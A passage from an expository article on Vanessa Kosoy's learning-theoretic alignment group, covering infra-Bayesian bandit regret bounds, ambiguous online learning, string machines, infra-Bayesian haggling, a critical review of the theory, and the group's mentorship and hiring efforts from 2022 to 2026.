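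Kosoy considers this a milestone because she had not been sure that the theory would pass the test. Someone still has to check it in the newer version of the framework. The agent is also a toy model, with a fixed set of observations and a limited number of steps. Szucs wrote that he was not an expert on interpretations of quantum mechanics. The work supports physicalism as a theory of what exists, but it does not bring a proof about an AI design much closer.

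In spring 2025 Szucs taught a six-week online course on learning theory, which he advertised with a collaborator from the Monastic Academy. In *Announcement*, Gergely and Kōshin asked for about four hours a week and the mathematical skill of a university maths student. Applicants had to submit their best attempt at two entry problems, one of them meant to be hard, and partial solutions were welcome. The course cost $200, but ARIA funded a full refund for anyone who completed it. Szucs had no concrete plans to repeat it. By July he had decided to leave for interests "unrelated to mathematics or AI alignment", according to the *ALTER Israel mid 2025 semiannual update*.

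### Learning from partial descriptions

The group's other main results are about regret. The first are in Kosoy's master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which she announced online as "Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits". In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms after the levers on slot machines, and sees only the outcome of the arm it chose. In Kosoy's version, each arm has an unknown credal set. In each round, an adversary picks a distribution from the set, and the outcome is drawn from it.

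This requires a different measure of regret from the usual one. Let V be the highest average reward that any arm guarantees against the adversary. Then

regret over T rounds = *T*V − the agent's expected total reward.

Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, and another gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. The second arm guarantees more, so V is 0.5. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent's target is 5,000. If the adversary sets the first arm's probability to 0.9, an agent that always plays the second arm still meets its target, even though it misses out on at least 3,000. The guarantee is much less useful when the world is merely complicated than when the unknown part of it might be hostile.

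In her thesis, Kosoy proved upper and lower bounds on regret for problems in which the arms and the average outcomes obey linear relations. For a large class of these problems, regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds, the same rate as in ordinary linear bandits. These results showed that an agent could learn quickly from partial descriptions, at least in a simple setting. She gave no guarantee about her algorithm's computing time.

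*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended this to a much broader class of problems, including some in which actions change the state of the world. Appel presented it at COLT, a conference on learning theory. Szucs had considered this subject when he was hired, but he is not an author.

Their main tool is a *decision-estimation coefficient*, which measures how much an agent can lose while learning almost nothing. The agent has a reference guess about the world and picks a distribution from which to draw its actions at random. An opponent looks for hypotheses that would produce nearly the same observations as the guess but make those actions perform badly. The coefficient is the expected regret the opponent can cause when the agent picks the best possible distribution. If it is small, an agent that keeps losing a lot must also be seeing evidence that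 its guess is wrong.

An earlier version of the coefficient, the constrained version, sets a sharp limit on how far a hypothesis can be from the guess. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* softens this limit, so that a hypothesis whose squared distance is twice the limit still counts, but at half weight. Appel and Kosoy used the softer limit to prove upper and lower bounds on regret. The bounds do not match exactly, but they are close enough to determine which problems an agent can learn with regret that grows as T raised to some power below 1. This paper, too, leaves out computing time.

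### Ambiguous predictions

Kosoy wrote the next paper, *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), alone. The learner in this paper makes predictions but receives no rewards, and it may give several answers at once. Suppose the true hypothesis says that tomorrow will bring rain or snow but not sun. The forecast "rain or snow" is correct in either case, and "rain" is correct only if it rains. "Rain, snow or sun" is a mistake even if it rains, because the true hypothesis rules out sun. The learner therefore cannot avoid mistakes simply by predicting every outcome.

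The main theorem sorts every class of hypotheses into one of three groups by how many mistakes the best learner makes in N rounds. Ignoring logarithmic factors, that number either stays constant, grows as the square root of N or grows as fast as N. Over 10,000 rounds, the second rate gives about a hundred mistakes and the third gives thousands.

A reader of Kosoy's announcement, *New Paper: Ambiguous Online Learning*, asked why anyone trying to solve alignment would need to invent ambiguous online learning. Kosoy replied that a safe learning algorithm must come with guarantees about how well it generalises, since otherwise nobody knows whether it will infer the intended goal from its training data. She also expects a definition of a person's values to rest on similar guarantees, because those values are roughly whatever goal the person is provably good at pursuing. She guesses that strong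 guarantees need a theory of *compositional learning*, in which an agent builds its model of the world one part at a time, and the paper was a first attempt to define an incomplete model.

The paper's results are far from sufficient for aligning an AI. Kosoy acknowledged that her attempts to get efficient compositional algorithms from the paper "haven't produced much so far", and she was already more optimistic about other approaches.

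### What a computer can learn in time

In October 2026 the group returned to the question of computing time, which the thesis had left open. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes an algorithm for a special case of the 2024 problem. The algorithm's regret grows as the square root of T, up to logarithmic factors, and its running time is polynomial in T and the size of the problem. Vinayak Pathak also works at CORAL.

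The algorithm tracks a region of average outcomes that there is reason to consider possible, and plays the arm whose worst outcome within that region is best. The region starts small, so the estimates of these worst outcomes are optimistic. If an arm does about as well as estimated, little is lost. If the average outcome falls outside the region, the algorithm enlarges the region to include it. This can happen only a few times, because each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor.

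A simpler version plays each arm for a fixed number of rounds before checking, which gives regret of about T^(2/3) over T rounds. The better version checks after every round and stops early when the outcomes look wrong. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, checking every round reduces the regret from 10,000 to 1,000.

This works when the possible arms and the possible outcomes each form a ball. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes instead form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions), or if the arms form a general flat-sided shape. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. This is a serious restriction, because a simplex is the natural shape whenever the agent has to track the probability of each event in a finite list. Kosoy and Pathak call their result "a small step" towards the efficient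 learners that alignment may need.

They also disclosed that they had brainstormed with OpenAI's models over several months, had proved the hardness results and the weaker bound mostly themselves, and had given their notes to GPT-6 Astra, which improved the bound to the square root of T. AI models also drafted the appendix proofs from the authors' notes, over several rounds of corrections. In 2022 ALTER had wanted a mathematician who could take one of Kosoy's problems and prove something with little guidance. Four years later an AI model did part of that job, though only after two people had chosen the problem and solved a weaker version of it.

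## Mentorships and the search for another researcher, 2022–2026

Kosoy also tried to train researchers. She did much of this through MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers, called scholars, with mentors. The article on infra-Bayesian logic came out of the programme in July 2023, and on 31 October Kosoy advertised an agent foundations track for the next cohort. According to *Open Thread 301*, a discussion page on the blog Astral Codex Ten, it would run from 17 January to 8 March 2024 in Berkeley, California, and scholars would get talks and workshops as well as a mentor.

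According to MATS's *Agent Foundations*, ideal candidates had proved difficult original theorems and could turn a vague mathematical idea into a rigorous one. They needed a background in the theory of computation, probability, topology and functional analysis, and had to answer some mathematical problems to apply. These requirements were close to those of the 2022 job, but scholars would get much more help. Kosoy offered a weekly one-hour group video call and detailed comments on drafts, and she usually replied to written messages within a day or two.

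In each of two projects from this period, a scholar used that help to develop an idea that Kosoy had already sketched.

### String machines

An agent can represent a hypothesis about its environment as an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads its input. Learning algorithms for such hypotheses often take time that grows with the number of states, and an automaton with a short description can have a huge number of them. For example, checking that each of 20 letters appears in a text a multiple of three times takes 60 states in total if each letter has its own three-state automaton, but 3 to the power of 20, or about 3.5 billion, if a single automaton does the whole job.

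In *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, Çataltepe and Kosoy (2024) studied a way to describe the small automata and their connections instead. A *string machine* is a network of transducers, automata that produce an output as they read. Each transducer has a primary input, which determines how its state changes, and may have auxiliary inputs, which it can copy into its output. The output can become another transducer's input. It can also be a new string machine, which a component called a *meta-vertex* runs.

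The danger is that the outputs grow out of control. If every transducer in a chain doubles the size of what it receives, a chain of 20 turns one symbol into about a million. Çataltepe and Kosoy therefore assigned a size to every input and output and limited how much a transducer can add. Under their conditions, there are fixed numbers *a*, *b* and *c* for each output such that

size of output ≤ *a* × (size of primary input) + *b* × (size of largest auxiliary input) + *c*.

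So in any fixed network without a meta-vertex, the total size of the primary inputs grows at most in proportion to the size of the network's external input. If each transducer takes time proportional to its primary input, the network's running time also grows at most in proportion to the external input.

A chain that gets longer needs further conditions. Çataltepe and Kosoy proved that the total grows only polynomially with the number of transducers, N, if *c* grows polynomially, *a* + *b* stays below a fixed limit, and *a* + *b* exceeds 1 only about log N times. In a chain of 1,000 transducers, for example, ten doublings would multiply the size by 1,024, roughly the length of the chain, while a thousand doublings would multiply it by a number with 302 digits.

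The scholar's forum version of *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* also uses palindromes to show what a meta-vertex adds. No ordinary automaton can recognise every palindrome, because it would have to store an arbitrarily long first half, but a string machine can do it by building a second machine as it reads. For each letter, it adds a checker to the front of a chain. The checker deletes the first letter of a word if that letter matches its own and reports failure otherwise. The meta-vertex then runs the finished chain on the original word. For "level", the checkers delete every letter and the word passes. For "lever", the first checker is for "r" but the word starts with "l", so the word is rejected.

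Çataltepe conjectured that string machines made of finite-state transducers, without a meta-vertex, can recognise only what ordinary automata can. The project produced only a sketch of a proof, and it left open how much machines with a meta-vertex can recognise. Its results concern how compactly an agent could store its hypotheses and how fast it could run them. An agent would still need a way to find the right string machine from its observations, which is the harder part of learning.

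### Haggling

The other scholar, who posts as "hannagabor", expanded a draft of Kosoy's into *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, which appeared in May 2024. It describes how two agents might learn to cooperate in a repeated game even though they weren't designed for each other or for that game.

Each agent starts with a finite list of full or partial hypotheses about the other players. The agent then repeats the following steps:

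1. It discards every hypothesis that its observations have contradicted.
2. Among the remaining hypotheses, it finds those that promise the highest reward.
3. It picks one of these at random, with probabilities given by its prior.
4. It plays the best policy for that hypothesis until an observation contradicts it.

Every list includes a hypothesis that allows the other players to do anything. Nothing can contradict it, so the agent always has at least one true hypothesis, which is how the algorithm avoids the grain-of-truth problem. But this hypothesis guarantees only what the agent can secure against the worst possible opponents.

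The main theorem is that if any hypothesis on the list is true, a sufficiently patient agent will get at least about as much as that hypothesis guarantees. The proof relies on the agent's optimism. The agent never follows a hypothesis that guarantees less than the true one, and for as long as a false hypothesis fits the observations, the agent gets roughly what that hypothesis guarantees. It loses out only around the times when it switches hypotheses, and a finite list limits the number of switches. The theorem also requires that, under each hypothesis, the agent can always get back to where it started. This rules out traps, such as an opponent who cooperates until the first betrayal and then defects for ever.

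Suppose two agents in a prisoner's dilemma get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent starts with the hypothesis that it can get 3 by exploiting the other. Both defect, get 1, and discard that hypothesis. They then try less ambitious hypotheses, lowering their demands until both can be met at once.

The agents still have to coordinate. In some of their hypotheses, a certain sequence of moves works as a password: once the agent plays it, the other player cooperates for as long as the agent does. If both agents happen to finish their passwords at the same time, each sees the other start cooperating, neither hypothesis is contradicted, and the cooperation lasts. If they finish at different times, they try other passwords.

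An agent with somewhat more ambitious hypotheses will hold out for longer and may get a better deal, in which it sometimes defects while the other cooperates. But if it holds out for too long, the other agent may lower its demand all the way to 1, which it can get by always defecting. After that, the other agent has no reason to change, and both players probably defect forever. With three or more players, some can also form a coalition and lock in their demands before everyone has found the best outcome.

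Only the guarantee for a single agent has a proof. The claims about the outcome of the bargaining are informal, and one weakness is that the agents may accidentally use up many of their passwords before their demands are compatible. In a later review, Kosoy called the work potentially an important step, though she noted that she was hardly impartial, since she had guided it and it built on her ideas. She also wrote that there was "not even a rigorous conjecture at present" about when agents would reach this kind of outcome. The work appeals to her because ordinary game theory gives little basis for predicting what happens in repeated games, where permanent cooperation and permanent defection can both be Nash equilibria.

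### A critic of infra-Bayesianism

MATS pointed candidates to Kosoy's survey and to David Matolcsi's *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*, published in February 2023. Matolcsi had discussed the theory with Kosoy and wrote several articles about it that spring, including a non-technical introduction.

His most important doubt was whether an infra-Bayesian agent could act well with only partial descriptions. He accepted that its hypotheses could be less detailed than a Bayesian agent's, but suspected that they would still have to be unfeasibly detailed. Suppose a robot knows exactly how a kettle works but has no hypothesis about whether the kitchen floor will bear its weight. Because it plans for the worst, it expects to fall through the floor, so its knowledge of the kettle is useless.

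Matolcsi also thought the worst-case rule was unnecessarily paranoid. He saw the *monotonicity principle*, which kept a physicalist agent from judging it bad that a computation was running, as a sign of a deeper problem. He also doubted that a computer could run the theory efficiently, a question on which there had been little research.

According to Matolcsi, Kosoy hoped that researchers would find approximations that a computer could run, and guessed that real AI systems would be approximately infra-Bayesian, so the ideal theory would help people understand them. He expected her to add that ordinary Bayesianism was not a real alternative, because no agent has hypotheses that describe the world completely. Matolcsi was not persuaded, and guessed that only the basic Bayesian insight, that an agent updates its beliefs on evidence, would be useful for understanding how an AI thinks.

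Some of these objections have weakened since then. Marcus Ogren published a version of physicalism without the monotonicity principle in April 2025, and Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case in 2026. But the group's regret bounds don't resolve the doubt about detail, because they compare the agent's reward with what its true hypothesis guarantees, and a vague hypothesis may guarantee very little.

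### The programme of 2025

In February 2025 Kosoy proposed a mentorship programme of her own. *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (2025) described paid research for two to four people from about 31 May to 31 August. Participants would work mostly online and have a weekly video call with Kosoy. They would also spend two weeks in June at a workshop in Israel or Europe, with travel and lodging paid. She was still working out the plan, the logistics and the funding.

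Applicants would fill in a form and then take a test of several mathematical problems in early April. Applications would close on 1 May, and Kosoy would announce her decisions soon afterwards. She expected most applicants to be doctoral students or postdocs in mathematics or computer science. Applicants needed no formal credentials, but they had to have proved original, non-trivial theorems and be considering alignment research as a long-term career.

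Participants would choose a project from Kosoy's list and could work alone or in a group. In a typical project, they would write a more detailed or rigorous explanation of an existing idea in the LTA, and perhaps prove some basic results that later researchers would need. She linked to five projects by her former MATS scholars, including *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, as examples of the right difficulty. The likely topics included metacognitive agents, an extension of the bridge transform to infinite sets, and, again, string machines.

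This was a much more modest task than the one ALTER had set in 2022, when it wanted someone to produce new results with little or no guidance. Explaining an existing idea properly is also useful for an agenda that many readers have found hard to follow. Brittany Gelb was working on the same problem, and between May and December 2025 she published five introductory articles on infra-Bayesianism, with separate proofs. But Kosoy had made the work easier without relaxing the requirements for applicants much. Someone who can already prove original theorems may prefer to spend the summer on their own research, particularly if they need publications for an academic job.

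To encourage applications, Kosoy called the LTA "our last best chance for solving the technical alignment problem" and told mathematicians who could contribute that it was probably the most important thing they could do. Even so, she reported that interest was "modest". She asked people who had decided against applying, or who met the requirements but were not interested, what had held them back and what would change their minds.

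Only one reader answered Kosoy's question directly. They had put off the decision until after Gergely Szucs's online course on learning theory, because the timing made the course and the programme seem loosely connected. Before Kosoy asked, Vinayak Pathak had said that he wanted to see the list of projects first because applying took a fair amount of work, and she added examples to the post. These replies are too few to explain the low interest. The uncertain funding may have contributed, because applicants had to complete a mathematics test for a programme that might not happen.

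Kosoy added a note to the post saying that she had cancelled that year's programme for lack of funding, and suggested that people who wanted her as a mentor apply to PIBBSS, which runs a funded summer research fellowship in AI safety.

### PIBBSS and the appeal for a third researcher

In January 2026 Kosoy invited applications to work with her in that summer's PIBBSS fellowship. She reused most of the previous year's text, including the applicant requirements and the description of a typical project. The main difference was that she no longer had to organise and fund a programme herself. PIBBSS could also apply its own selection criteria, for which she took no responsibility.

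In 2025, Kosoy told applicants that outstanding participants would be prime candidates for grants or jobs she hoped to create. The 2026 call specified that exceptional fellows might get a further paid research fellowship at CORAL, depending on funding and other circumstances. CORAL could therefore work with someone for a summer before deciding whether to pay them for longer.

Kosoy also used Manifund, a website where people can fund individual projects, to try to raise money for a third CORAL researcher. The undated appeal does not list Szucs, so it probably came after he decided to leave in 2025. The money would have paid for about a year of salary, employment costs, administration and conference travel. The new researcher would have received training and then worked on papers with Kosoy and Appel.

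Kosoy said the project could fail if the group did not find a suitable researcher, hired one who was not skilled enough, or chose a research direction that was largely unsuccessful. All three risks were realistic, given how few people had applied for earlier openings and how the first hire had turned out. The appeal raised no money and received no comments.

CORAL did gain another researcher by October 2026. He was Vinayak Pathak, the reader who had asked to see the project list before applying.

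### What the new researcher would work on

The appeal listed three main areas of research, compared with ten problems in 2022. The newest is *compositional learning theory*, the study of how a learner can exploit the world being made of parts. Suppose a device has 20 dials with ten settings each, and each dial controls a separate light. There are 10 to the power of 20 combinations of settings, but a learner that knows the dials are separate can test them one at a time and needs at most 200 trials. Kosoy wants to prove that learners can reduce the data and computing time they need in this way without being told in advance what the parts are.

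String machines are one possible language for describing the parts. Çataltepe and Kosoy also suggested that if one of today's machine-learning systems copes with an environment that would take an astronomical number of states to describe as a single automaton, it must be using a more compact structure, because it can't handle the states one by one. A theory of that structure might explain why deep learning generalises so well. If it doesn't, Kosoy hopes the theory will lead to new algorithms that can compete with deep learning and have strong guarantees. That is a very ambitious goal for a group of this size, and developers would adopt such an algorithm only if it also performed well enough.

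The work on *metacognitive agents* continues the research on Turing reinforcement learning from the 2022 list, in which an agent learns by running programs as well as by observing the world. Kosoy now expects more from this research, which she thinks could explain how an agent reasons with symbols, how it handles mathematical facts it has not had time to work out, and how it learns to learn. It might also help with traps, since an agent that can reason well about an irreversible action may not need to try it. It would also give researchers a formal description of an AI that improves itself.

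The remaining area is *multi-agency*, the theory of several agents that learn about one another. The group is trying more than one way to address the grain-of-truth problem with infra-Bayesianism, including haggling. In her review of *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, Kosoy called multi-agency one of the most confusing and difficult parts of a general theory of agents, and said she was unsure what a solution would look like, even in broad outline.

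She also listed many reasons why alignment depends on it. An AI and its user are two agents, and the AI may have to represent the user in dealings with other people. It may have several users who disagree. If it builds a more capable successor, the two are also separate agents. Other powerful AIs with different goals may also exist.

Kosoy sees two ways to turn the idea of haggling into a proper theory. Researchers could decide that agents should reach the outcomes of haggling and look for efficient algorithms that do. Or they could prove that any agent that learns well enough on its own, as measured by regret bounds and perhaps some further conditions, will end up haggling. Such a proof would be especially valuable to CORAL because the group's existing work on single agents would then form a large part of a theory of multiple agents.
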